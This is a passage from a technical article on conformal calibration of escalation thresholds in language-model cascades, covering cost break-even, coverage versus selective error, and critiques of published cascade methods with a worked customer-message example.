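# Conformal escalation thresholds for model cascades: error control under drifting traffic and when to recalibrate

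## Model cascades, conformal calibration and the error a threshold can bound

A model cascade answers queries with two or more machine-learning models in a fixed order, from cheapest to most expensive. Each query goes first to a small model. If that model's answer looks reliable, the service returns it to the user as an accepted answer. Otherwise, the service sends the query to a larger, more expensive model, which is called escalation (or deferral in some papers). The cascade saves money on the queries it doesn't escalate.

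A model cascade usually returns the small model's answer if its confidence score clears a threshold, and otherwise sends the query to the large model. A lenient threshold lets wrong answers through, while a strict one sends the large model queries that the small model could have answered. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that compute a threshold from labelled examples and give an error guarantee for it. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, provided that live queries resemble the labelled ones. Traffic on a running service drifts away from any fixed set of examples, so the operator has to decide when to recompute the threshold.

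### What a cascade costs

Cascades of classifiers, which pick from a known set of labels, are older than commercial language models. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) applied cascades to language models sold by the query, and later papers treat it as the pioneering work. They started from the difference in price between models. In March 2023, the same amount of input text cost 150 times as much on OpenAI's GPT-4 as on GPT-J, a small open model hosted by Textsynth.

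The FrugalGPT cascade uses a scoring function, a small regression model that reads a query and an answer and outputs a reliability score between 0 and 1. It has one threshold per stage. On a dataset of financial headlines, where the task is to tell which way the gold price is moving, the learned cascade queried GPT-J first and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it queried a second cheap model, J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and went on to GPT-4 if that answer also scored too low. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate.

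Those two thresholds were chosen to maximise accuracy on the training examples for a given average cost per query. The procedure limits spending but does not cap errors. A threshold of 0.96, for example, does not mean that 96% of accepted answers are right. This is the main criticism of ordinary confidence thresholds in *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026). An operator who has promised users at most 5% wrong answers has no formula for converting that promise into a threshold, and must search for one again with every new pair of models.

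The cost side is simpler. Write c₁ for the cost of a small-model call, c₂ for a large-model call, and a for the acceptance rate, meaning the share of queries whose small-model answer the cascade accepts. Every query pays for the small model and only the escalated ones pay for the large model as well, so the expected cost per query is

c₁ + (1 − a)c₂.

Sending every query to the large model costs c₂ per query. The cascade is cheaper only if the acceptance rate a is greater than c₁/c₂. Dou and colleagues derive this condition, as do Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*. When the large model costs 2.7 times as much as the small one, the cascade must accept more than 37% of queries to save money. At 80% acceptance it costs 1.54 units against 2.7, a saving of 43%. Below the break-even point the cascade costs more than the large model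 alone, and every escalated query also waits for two model calls in sequence. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) makes the same point about hard workloads, where a small model that often fails leaves little to save because each escalation is a complete run of the large model.

The running example from here on is an invented service that receives 10,000 customer messages a day and matches each one to an entry in a fixed list of request types, so every answer is clearly right or wrong. A small-model call costs 1 unit, including any computation needed for the confidence score, and a large-model call costs 10. Routine messages make up 80% of the traffic. The cascade accepts the small model's answer on 75% of them, and 2% of those accepted answers are wrong. The other 20% of messages are hard. The cascade accepts the small model's answer on 30% of them, and 20% of those accepted answers are wrong.

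| Per day | Queries | Accepted | Wrong accepted answers | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 6,000 | 120 | 2,000 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 600 | 120 | 1,400 |
| All | 10,000 | 6,600 | 240 | 3,400 |

The acceptance rate is 66%, far above the break-even rate of 10%. The day's bill is 10,000 × 1 for the small model plus 3,400 × 10 for the large one, or 44,000 units. That averages 4.4 units per query, compared with 10 for the large model alone.

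Once the small model has answered, its cost is sunk, so escalation is worthwhile only if the expected gain in quality justifies the full 10 units of a large-model call, not just the 9-unit difference between the two prices. Elbakoury and colleagues found that a rule using the difference escalates too often and sometimes loses money. A flat price per query can also mislead, because hard queries tend to be long and long queries cost more. Elbakoury and colleagues work out an extreme case for a router, which chooses a model before any answer exists. With a large model 25 times as expensive, sending it 2% of requests seems to cut the bill by a factor of 16.9, but the factor is 1.46 if those requests use 100 times as many tokens as the rest. The running example keeps its flat prices, but a real operator should measure cost on the escalated queries.

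### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction dates from the late 1990s. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005) sets out its theory, and the second edition (2022) adds a chapter on protecting algorithms against changes in the distribution of the data. The original method needs a lot of computation. Most applications use split (or inductive) conformal prediction, a variant from 2002 that needs less. It leaves the trained model unchanged and requires only a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training.

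Conformal prediction returns a prediction set, a list of all the answers that remain plausible for a query, rather than a single answer. The operator picks an error level α, say 0.1, and aims for coverage of at least 1 − α, where coverage is the share of queries whose prediction set contains the correct answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the method in four steps.

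1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer fits the model's output for the query. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to that answer.
2. Compute the score of the *correct* answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
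4. For a new query, put into the prediction set every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose we calibrate on 1,000 labelled messages from the running example, with α = 0.1. The position is ⌈1,001 × 0.9⌉ = 901, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score, say 0.85. For a new message, the small model gives "refund" a probability of 0.72, "exchange" 0.20 and "late delivery" 0.05, with the remainder spread over other types. The scores for these three are 0.28, 0.80 and 0.95. The first two are under the threshold, so the prediction set is refund and exchange.

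Coverage follows from an argument about ranks that assumes only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration examples and the new query together would not change their joint distribution. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) describes this as every ordering of the same values being equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, although exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence.

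Adding the unseen score of the new query's correct answer to the n calibration scores gives n + 1 scores. For simplicity, we assume that no two are equal. If every ordering is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to n + 1. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. This happens when the new score's rank among all n + 1 is k or lower, so the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up. Without ties, the probability also exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). In the example, it is 901/1,001, or 90.01%.

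The rank argument also explains the "+1" in the formula, because the new query takes up one of the positions. An operator who took the 900th smallest of 1,000 scores would get 900/1,001, just under the target. With very few examples, the formula can give a position beyond the end of the list. For eight examples at α = 0.1, it gives the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only safe prediction set is the full list of answers.

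The proof assumes nothing about the model or the quality of the score. Angelopoulos and Bates give the limiting case, in which the scores are pure noise. Coverage still holds because the sets become random samples of the possible answers, large enough to include the right one often enough. A cascade built on such scores would be valid but useless. Elbakoury and colleagues give a similar example in which a router predicts a 90% chance of success for every request, and the small model is right on 90% of them. The prediction is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate *which* requests will fail. If the large model is right 99% of the time and the target is 98%, the router has to send 88.9% of traffic to the large model, which leaves almost no savings. The calibration set provides the guarantee, but the savings depend on how well the score separates easy queries from hard ones, which no calibration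 procedure can supply.

### An average, and what one calibration set gives

The probability in the rank argument is taken over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new query. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Shafer and Vovk stress that the stated confidence applies to the procedure before any data arrive. Afterwards, it may no longer be a sensible betting probability for a particular prediction. For example, an empty prediction set is certainly wrong, even when the method that produced it is right 95% of the time.

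The average over calibration sets matters a lot for a cascade because the operator uses a single set to fix the threshold, then applies that threshold to 10,000 messages a day until somebody replaces it. If that set was an unlucky draw, the error rate is above the target every day, and more traffic does not reduce it.

The size of this effect can be calculated exactly. For a fixed calibration set, coverage over an unlimited number of new queries depends on which calibration set was drawn. If the scores are continuous, this coverage follows a Beta distribution (a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. Angelopoulos and Bates credit the formula to Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). For α = 0.1, it gives the following.

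| Calibration set | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 examples | Beta(181, 20) | 2.1 points | 86.4% to 93.3% |
| 1,000 examples | Beta(901, 100) | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% |

About one calibration set in six gives true coverage below 88% with 200 examples, compared with about one in fifty with 1,000. At the low end of the range for 200 examples, the prediction sets miss the correct answer on roughly 1,360 of the day's 10,000 messages, instead of the 1,000 the operator had planned for. The spread in coverage shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes, which seems reasonable at α = 0.1.

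A larger calibration set does not remove the chance of falling short of the target. Even with 1,000 examples, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage a little under 90%, because the distribution centres on the target. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the threshold in use meets the target has to aim for higher coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes running the same procedure at a stricter level α′, chosen so that the Beta distribution leaves only a 5% chance of coverage below 1 − α. This selects a later score in the sorted list, the 188th smallest instead of the 181st with 200 examples, and the 916th instead of the 901st with 1,000. Vovk also gives a shortcut that needs no Beta tables, subtracting √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from α, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The shortcut is crude at small n. With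 200 examples and δ = 0.05, it selects the 199th score, and the prediction sets would be much larger than they need to be.

These statements about a single calibration set require more than exchangeability, which guarantees only the average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove them for independent draws from one distribution, because the sample's quantiles reliably settle near the true ones only in that case.

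An error rate averaged over all queries can also hide differences between groups. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate overall that errs on 10% of men and 0% of women, a figure that would satisfy neither group. Vovk also shows that when queries vary continuously, no method that guarantees coverage for each individual query can be useful, because it would have to return nearly everything as plausible. The operator can get guarantees for a few groups fixed in advance by sorting the calibration examples by group and computing a separate threshold for each. In the running example, hard queries are a fifth of the traffic, so a calibration set of 1,000 would hold about 200 of them, and their threshold would have the wider uncertainty shown in the table's first row.

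### Five quantities an operator might want to bound

The classical theorem controls the coverage of prediction sets, but users of a cascade see only a single answer from one of two models. At least four other quantities are closer to what an operator would promise, and they can differ a lot on the same traffic.

The *accepted-error rate* is the number of wrong accepted answers divided by all queries. *Selective error* is the same number divided by accepted answers only. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, show how far apart the two can be: a stage that accepts 10 queries out of 100 and gets two of them wrong has an accepted-error rate of 2% and a selective error of 20%. The link between them is the acceptance rate, since

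accepted-error rate = acceptance rate × selective error.

In the running example, the 240 wrong accepted answers give an accepted-error rate of 240/10,000 = 2.4% and a selective error of 240/6,600 = 3.6%.

A stricter threshold can only remove accepted answers, so it cannot raise the accepted-error rate, which reaches zero when the cascade accepts nothing (at a cost of 11 units per query, one more than the large model alone). But a stricter threshold can raise the selective error. If it removed 100 accepted answers that were all correct, the selective error in the example would rise from 3.64% to 3.69%. This difference determines which conformal methods apply to each quantity.

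Coverage does not directly give either the accepted-error rate (the share of all queries whose answers are accepted and wrong) or the selective error (the share of accepted answers that are wrong). Suppose the prediction sets miss the correct answer on 10% of queries, as α = 0.1 permits, and the cascade accepts an answer whenever it is the only one in its set. The coverage guarantee does not determine which queries those are. If the cascade accepts 6,600 of 10,000 queries, the 1,000 misses might all be on escalated queries, so that no accepted answer is wrong. They could also all be on accepted queries, which would make the accepted-error rate 10% and the selective error about 15%. Dou and colleagues can bound the probability that an answer is both accepted and wrong, but to bound the error rate among accepted answers, they must also assume that coverage still holds after selection. They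 acknowledge that standard conformal prediction does not imply this.

*Agreement with the large model* is the share of accepted answers that the large model would have repeated. It is an attractive target because the large model can supply the reference answers, so nobody has to check them by hand. But the large model is sometimes wrong. On about 6% of all examples in the FrugalGPT headlines data, GPT-4 was wrong and a given cheap model was right. An agreement target counts each of those correct answers as a failure. It also misses every mistake the two models share.

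*End-to-end error* is the share of all queries for which the user receives a wrong answer, whichever model gave it. In the running example, if the large model errs on 5% of the escalated queries, a figure assumed for illustration, it gives 170 wrong answers a day. The user then receives 240 + 170 = 410 wrong answers a day, an end-to-end error of 4.1%. A limit on the accepted-error rate, even if kept perfectly, would not control the large model's 170 errors.

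Assume further that the large model would have erred on 66 of the 6,600 accepted queries, repeating 40 of the small model's 240 mistakes, answering the other 200 correctly, and adding 26 errors of its own. Used alone, it would then make 236 errors a day, or 2.4%. The two models disagree on 226 accepted answers, so they agree on 96.6%. Counting every disagreement as a small-model mistake would give 226, close to the true 240, but only 200 of the disagreements are errors by the small model.

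| Quantity | Counted over | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | all queries | depends on α, cannot be read off the counts |
| Accepted-error rate | all queries | 2.4% |
| Selective error | accepted answers | 3.6% |
| Agreement with the large model | accepted answers | 96.6% (illustrative) |
| End-to-end error | all queries | 4.1% (illustrative) |

Calculating a cascade's end-to-end error requires the large model's accuracy on escalated queries, which are harder than the rest of the traffic, so its average accuracy does not apply. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate the accuracy of a two-model cascade as the acceptance rate times the small model's accuracy on accepted queries, plus the escalation rate times the large model's accuracy on escalated queries. In their example, half the traffic is easy and half is hard. The small model accepts only the easy half and answers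 all of it correctly, while the large model gets all the easy queries right but only 20% of the hard ones. The cascade is therefore right 60% of the time, but using the large model's overall accuracy of 60% for the escalated queries would give 80%. In the running example, applying the large model's overall 2.4% error rate to the 3,400 escalated queries would predict about 320 wrong answers a day from the whole cascade, when the actual number is 410.

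The dependence also helps the cascade. Suppose two models are each right half the time, independently. If a perfect check accepts the first model's answer exactly when it is correct, the pair reaches 75% accuracy. Real checks are far from perfect, but this is how FrugalGPT could beat GPT-4 on accuracy while calling it less often. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) concludes that a cascade's accuracy at a given threshold depends on how the threshold sorts queries by both models' correctness. A score that spots the small model's errors very well improves accuracy little if the large model fails on the same queries.

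For this reason, evaluations often compare a cascade with the large model alone. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) makes this comparison for scoring decisions in educational assessment, using small and large models from three families. At the chosen thresholds, the cascades cut costs by 49% to 81%. The paper measures quality by kappa, a statistic of agreement corrected for chance. In the GPT family, the cascade's kappa was 0.007 below the large model's, with a confidence interval from 0.020 below to 0.005 above. In the Claude family, it was 0.017 below, with an interval extending to 0.039 below. Neither loss is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the second interval includes losses that would matter to some users. Results like these estimate the loss at one threshold on one dataset, but do not bound the loss on future queries.

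With the illustrative numbers, the running example's cascade makes 174 more errors a day than the large model alone and saves 56,000 units, or about 320 units per extra error. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a misfiled customer message, which no statistical method can determine.

The operator chooses the limits, which in the running example are an accepted-error rate of at most 3% and a selective error of at most 5%. The accepted-error limit caps the number of wrong small-model answers leaving the service each day. The selective limit protects users who have to rely on a small-model answer. Both are stated as error rates because a target relative to the large model's quality can allow a large increase in errors. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that if the large model is 99% accurate, a target of "95% of the large model's quality" permits an accuracy of 94.05%, which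 lets the error rate grow from 1% to 5.95%.

The service currently meets both limits. It produces 240 wrong accepted answers a day, while the accepted-error limit allows 300 and the selective limit allows 330 at the current acceptance rate. If acceptance fell below 60%, the selective limit would become the tighter one, because 5% of accepted answers would then be fewer than 300. The 600 accepted hard queries deserve the most attention. One in five is answered wrongly, so they account for half of the errors but only 9% of accepted answers. Both limits average these queries with the rest, so the service can meet them despite this high error rate.

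## Escalating when the prediction set holds more than one answer

A cascade can escalate based on the size of the small model's conformal prediction set, accepting the answer if the set contains exactly one and escalating otherwise. *CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used set size to choose between an ordinary language model and a slower reasoning model. With a pair of Llama-based models, this saved 6% to 14% of the reasoning model's output tokens on six benchmarks, and accuracy stayed within two points of the reasoning model's. *CP-Router* chose α by an entropy criterion that rewards varied set sizes and an even split between one-answer sets and the rest. An α chosen this way balances the load between the two models but does not indicate how many errors users will see.

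Dou and colleagues treat α as an error limit and allow any number of models. Their method, Conformal Cascade, needs only a model's answers, so it also works with commercial services that don't return its probabilities.

### From sampled answers to a decision

For each query, Conformal Cascade samples the small model 16 times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ. The nonconformity score of an answer is 1 minus its share of the 16 samples. The operator samples each model the same way on the calibration set and computes a separate threshold for each by split conformal prediction. If a live query's prediction set holds exactly one answer, the cascade returns it. Otherwise, the next model repeats the procedure. If the last model's set doesn't hold exactly one answer either, the cascade returns that model's most frequent answer.

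Dou and colleagues give the example of a question where 16 samples split 10, 4, 1 and 1 between options A, B, C and D. The scores are 6/16 = 0.375 for A, 12/16 = 0.75 for B, and 15/16 = 0.9375 for both C and D. They work through thresholds of 0.50 and 0.80, and the other two rows below follow from the same formula.

| Threshold | Prediction set | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | empty | escalate |
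| 0.50 | A | accept A |
| 0.80 | A, B | escalate |
| 0.95 | A, B, C, D | escalate |

The paper links the threshold of 0.50 to a small α, but under its own formula that threshold corresponds to a large α. A smaller α selects a larger calibration score as the threshold, which lets more answers into the set. An operator who tightens the error limit therefore moves down the table, from accepting A to escalating.

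Moving up the table also eventually leads to escalation, because the prediction set is empty whenever the most frequent answer's share is below 1 minus the threshold. At 0.30, an answer needs 70% of the samples to qualify, and A has only 62.5%. (An appendix to the paper says that empty sets occur only at thresholds below 1/16, which doesn't match the scoring formula.) The cascade accepts A only when the threshold is at least 0.375, A's score, and below 0.75, the runner-up's score. Raising α therefore saves money only up to a point. At a threshold of zero, the lowest possible, the cascade accepts only unanimous answers.

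Calibration can push the threshold that low when the small model is more accurate than the target requires. Suppose its top answer is right on 97% of queries and α is 0.1. Giving every query a one-answer set would achieve 97% coverage, so the procedure tends to lower the threshold until some sets are empty and coverage approaches 90%. A service with a low threshold will therefore see many empty sets even without unfamiliar traffic. The question in the table, for example, is ordinary and gets an empty set at 0.30. These empty sets don't fit the interpretation in *Classification with Reject Option* by Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), where an empty set is a sign of novelty and a set with two labels is a sign of ambiguity. Dou and colleagues also call empty sets an out-of-distribution signal.

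The rule can also accept a top answer with a smaller share of the samples than one it escalates. At a threshold of 0.80, a split of 16 samples into 7, 3, 3 and 3 gives a one-answer set, because three samples are too few to qualify. The cascade accepts that answer with 44% of the samples, yet it escalates the original question, where A has 62.5%. This cannot happen at thresholds below 0.50, because no two answers can both have more than half the samples, so the rule becomes a cut-off on the top answer's share.

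The same rule works with probabilities instead of sample shares. The prediction set for the customer message in the earlier example contained both refund and exchange, so the cascade would escalate the message even though the small model gave refund a probability of 0.72.

### A bound on wrong accepted answers

Dou and colleagues prove that in a cascade of K models, each calibrated at level α, the probability of accepting a wrong answer from any of them is at most Kα.

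1. Let Aₖ be the event that model k is the first whose set holds exactly one answer. A query can stop at only one model, so the events A₁, …, A_K cannot overlap.
2. If Aₖ occurs, the cascade returns the only answer in model k's set. That answer is wrong exactly when the set misses the correct one. By the coverage guarantee, model k's set misses the correct answer with probability at most α, so the probability that the cascade stops at model k *and* returns a wrong answer is also at most α.
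3. Adding the probabilities of these K non-overlapping errors gives at most Kα.

The coverage in step 2 is over all queries, so the operator has to calibrate every model on a sample of all traffic, including queries that would never reach the larger models. To keep the cascade's total error within α, the operator can allow each of the K models an error of α/K, or divide α unevenly. The bound doesn't cover fallback answers from the last model.

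In the running example, the 3% limit on the accepted-error rate applies only to the small model, so α = 0.03 is enough. With 1,000 calibration messages, the threshold is the 971st smallest score. Like coverage, this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

This rule escalates more messages than necessary, though. The small model's sets must include the correct request type on 97% of all messages, including hard ones that the cascade escalates anyway. A set that lists two wrong types counts as a miss, even though the cascade returns neither. Calibrating directly on the wrong answers that the cascade accepts avoids this.

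Longer cascades have a looser bound and seem to add little accuracy. *Is Escalation Worth It?* compared cascades built from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best choice of a single model. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the rest.

Dou and colleagues can replace Kα with α under an extra assumption, selection preservation: among the queries that stop at model k, the set still contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. Averaging over all the stopping points then gives a total error probability of at most α. But a query stops at the small model only when the set holds one answer, so for that model they are assuming the selective-error limit itself, that at most a fraction α of the accepted answers are wrong, rather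 than proving it.

### Why coverage does not limit selective error

Suppose a cascade handles 1,000 queries with α = 0.1. On 600 of them, the small model's set holds several answers, always including the correct one. On the other 400, the set holds a single answer, which the cascade accepts, and 100 of those answers are wrong. The sets contain the correct answer for 900 of the 1,000 queries, exactly the 90% target, but 25% of the accepted answers are wrong.

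This is the worst case for an acceptance rate of 40%, because every miss falls on an accepted query. In general, coverage guarantees only that

selective error ≤ α / acceptance rate.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, describe two cases with two labels and 90% coverage. In the first, 80% of the sets hold only the correct label, 10% hold only the wrong one and 10% hold both, so about 11% of the one-label sets are wrong. In the second, 90% of the sets hold both labels and 10% hold only the wrong one, so every answer accepted without escalation would be wrong. In their experiments on images of skin conditions, one-label sets were right more often than the target required, but they attribute this to the network's confidence estimates, since conformal prediction does not guarantee it.

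The number of empty sets tightens the limit somewhat. For problems with two labels, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive an exact formula. An empty set always misses and a two-label set never does, so the one-label sets must account for the remaining misses:

selective error = (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets.

The formula assumes that the miss rate is exactly α. With more than two labels, sets of several answers can miss too, so the right-hand side becomes an upper limit. Suppose the running example's cascade, calibrated at α = 0.03, still accepts 6,600 of 10,000 messages and produces 100 empty sets. The limit on selective error is then (300 − 100)/6,600, or 3.0%, compared with 4.5% if we ignore the empty sets. The operator can count accepted messages and empty sets without knowing the correct labels, but the calculation is valid only while live traffic resembles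 the calibration set.

The gap between coverage and selective error also appears in real data. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which researchers would pursue a compound if its prediction set contained only "active". At α = 0.01, more than 30% of those sets were wrong.

One remedy is to recalibrate using only the calibration examples that the same rule would have selected. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the new sets have coverage of at least 1 − α among selected queries if the rule does not depend on the order of the examples. Jin and Ren extend the approach to more complicated selection rules, including rules based on the size of a preliminary prediction set. Recalibration gives valid sets, but a cascade needs single answers. In the example with 400 accepted queries, the single answers are right only 75% of the time, so the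 new sets need additional answers to reach 90% coverage. If the cascade then keeps only the queries whose new set still holds one answer, it has selected again, and the guarantee no longer applies.

*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) presents methods that select only sets the user counts as informative and keep the expected share of those sets that miss the correct answer at or below α. This is closer to what a cascade needs, but Jin and Ren point out that with a single query, the criterion reduces to the probability that the query is selected and its set misses the correct answer, which ordinary coverage already bounds. The criterion adds protection only when the operator selects from a batch, and a cascade usually has to answer each query as it arrives.

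The operator also cannot require sets of at most one answer and calibrate their coverage. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) explains that this constraint adds errors and abstentions together. In the running example, the "miss rate" would be 36.4%, because it would include the 3,400 escalated messages as well as the 240 wrong accepted answers.

### Accuracy and cost in the experiments

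Dou and colleagues tested two-model cascades from four families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral and Phi) on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks, for a total of 72 family-benchmark pairs. They used 30% of each benchmark for calibration and priced the large model at 2.7 times the small one.

At α = 0.10, the Llama cascade's prediction sets missed the correct answer on 13.0% of MedMCQA's medical questions, within the 20% that the two-model bound allows. If the selection preservation assumption held at both models, the miss rate would be at most 10%, yet Dou and colleagues consider their results consistent with it. They put the excess over 10% at 5.4 standard errors, counting only the variation from the 2,929 test questions. Including the variation from the roughly 1,250 calibration questions reduces it to about three standard errors, which is still hard to dismiss as chance.

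At the same α, the small Llama model's acceptance rate was 95.6% on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, and 0% on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two benchmarks of difficult questions. Of the 72 pairs, 33 had an acceptance rate of 0%, and the other 39 had rates of at least 10%.

The frequency score explains the abrupt drop. An answer that never appears in the 16 samples has a score of 1, the maximum. If the correct answer is missing from the samples on more than about 10% of calibration questions, the threshold at α = 0.10 is also 1. Every prediction set then contains every option, so the cascade accepts nothing, even when all 16 samples agree. On MMLU-Pro, the median set contained all ten options. The Llama cascade's sets always contained the correct answer there, but at most 56.4% of its final answers were right.

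At a price ratio of 2.7, a cascade breaks even when it accepts 37% of questions, and 31 of the 72 pairs exceeded that rate. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the Llama cascade accepted only 31.3%. It cost 6% more than always using the large model (2.86 against 2.70) and was 0.3 points more accurate (75.1% against 74.8%). Accepting sets of up to three answers cut the cost to 1.34 but lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, because the most frequent answer in a set can be wrong even when the set contains the right one.

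At the running example's break-even rate of 10%, 39 of the 72 pairs would save money. The other 33 would add the cost of the small model to every query and still send every query to the large one. An operator can check this in advance by counting one-answer sets on recent traffic. Dou and colleagues recommend using the large model alone if acceptance is below break-even.

These costs apply when the alternative is also to sample the large model 16 times and take a majority vote, but many services would call it once. If each sample costs as much as a full call, and a large-model call costs 2.7 times as much as a small-model call, 16 small-model samples cost nearly six times as much as one large-model answer. In the running example, the samples would cost 16 units and the large-model call 10. The service can stay within its budget of 1 unit only by computing its score from the probabilities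 in a single small-model call, as CP-Router does. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a score that produces more one-answer sets at the same coverage, which could raise acceptance further.

The main comparison covers only accuracy. Conformal Cascade beat the best ordinary confidence rule on 49 of the 72 pairs, tied on 6 and lost on 17. Dou and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings for their method and 12 for the alternatives, then chose those that scored best on the test questions, which an operator can't do before deployment. Some of the gains also come from only a few questions. The 4.3-point gain for Phi on GPQA-Diamond is six of 139 questions.

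Part of the explanation for these results is also doubtful. On AGI-Eval, a collection of standardised exams, the Phi cascade escalated every question and scored 45.7%, against 51.0% for the large model alone. Dou and colleagues attribute the loss to the fallback rule, which picks the most frequent answer within the large model's set. But any non-empty set contains the most frequent answer overall, so this rule and a plain majority vote can differ only in how they break ties. The same objection applies to their claim that filtering out rare answers produced the gains on MMLU-Pro. The accuracy results are therefore weaker evidence for the method than the proof of the Kα bound.

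### Answers without a fixed list

Conformal Cascade relies on counting identical answers, which is easy with multiple-choice options or a fixed list of request types. With open-ended answers, "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" would count as two answers and trigger a needless escalation. The operator needs one procedure to group answers by meaning and another to decide whether a group matches the reference answer. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that merging near-duplicates consistently made the sets smaller.

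Grouping does not help if the model never produces the correct answer. Li and colleagues use the share of calibration questions with no acceptable sampled answer to estimate the lowest miss rate that any threshold can guarantee. Drawing more samples lowers this minimum, with diminishing returns. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) sampled 50 answers per question and aimed for 90% coverage, but average coverage over 30 combinations of model and dataset was 65%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, coverage for the three main models was between 21% and 37%.

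A one-answer rule is riskier for open-ended answers than for multiple-choice questions. When the target is too strict for the small model on a multiple-choice question, every option enters the set and the cascade escalates. An open-ended set, however, can contain only answers that the model produced. If all the samples agree on the same wrong answer, the set has one member at any threshold, and the cascade accepts it. In one of Azizi's tests, the average set held just 1.2 answers and 30% of the sets missed the reference answer, so a one-answer rule would have accepted most of the questions without the target coverage. Before using the rule here, an operator would have to estimate the small model's lowest achievable miss rate and set α no lower than that.

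## Calibrating a confidence threshold to an error limit

Instead of using the one-answer rule, the operator can calibrate the threshold directly on the wrong answers that the cascade accepts. They give each of the small model's answers to a set of labelled examples a confidence score, such as the probability the model assigns to the answer, and count how many wrong answers the cascade would have accepted at each possible threshold.

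### The least a cascade must escalate

Some error limits are out of reach for a given small model unless the cascade escalates a large share of its traffic, and the operator can check this before calibrating anything. Write μ for the error rate the small model would have if it answered every query, α for the limit on selective error, and p for the share of queries the cascade accepts. Measured as a share of all queries, the accepted answers may contain at most αp errors. The escalated queries can account for at most 1 − p more, which happens if the small model would have got every one of them wrong. Together they must account for all of the small model's errors, so

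μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) derives this floor and applies it to language models that extract structured information from text. On one task, finding named entities, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 0.24, so with a limit of 0.10, any valid method must escalate at least 15.6% of the inputs. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an error of 0.42, the floor is 35.6%. More calibration data or a tighter statistical bound cannot lower these figures.

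A cascade reaches the floor only if its score ranks every wrong answer below every right one. Suppose that in the running example the small model would also have been wrong on 1,260 of the 3,400 escalated messages. Its overall error rate μ is then 1,500/10,000, or 15%, and the 5% limit on selective error requires escalating at least 10.5% of messages. The 3% limit on the accepted-error rate requires escalating at least 15% − 3% = 12%, or 1,200 messages a day, because each escalation removes at most one wrong answer. The cascade actually escalates 3,400, including 2,140 that the small model would have answered correctly, and a better score could avoid some of those escalations.

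The operator has to estimate μ from labelled queries, so the floor is uncertain too. With 1,000 labels, Kotte's correction at 95% confidence lowers the 10.5% by about 4 percentage points.

The floor also limits how much a cascade can save. The cascade can accept at most (1 − μ)/(1 − α) of its queries, and it saves money only if it accepts more than the break-even rate. The running example can accept up to 88%, well above its break-even rate of 10%. NQ Open, a set of factual questions, is a harder case. In Kotte's results, five models had an average error of 80.4% on it, so at a limit of 10% a cascade could accept at most 21.8% of the questions. At the price ratio of 2.7 that Dou and colleagues used, break-even is 37%, so no confidence score could make that cascade save money.

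### Bounding the accepted-error rate

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends split conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of error. For the accepted-error rate, the procedure has three steps.

1. Label n calibration queries drawn from all traffic, and record the small model's confidence score for each and whether its answer was right.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers whose scores reach it. These are the wrong answers the cascade would have accepted.
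3. Choose the loosest threshold for which (wrong accepted answers + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

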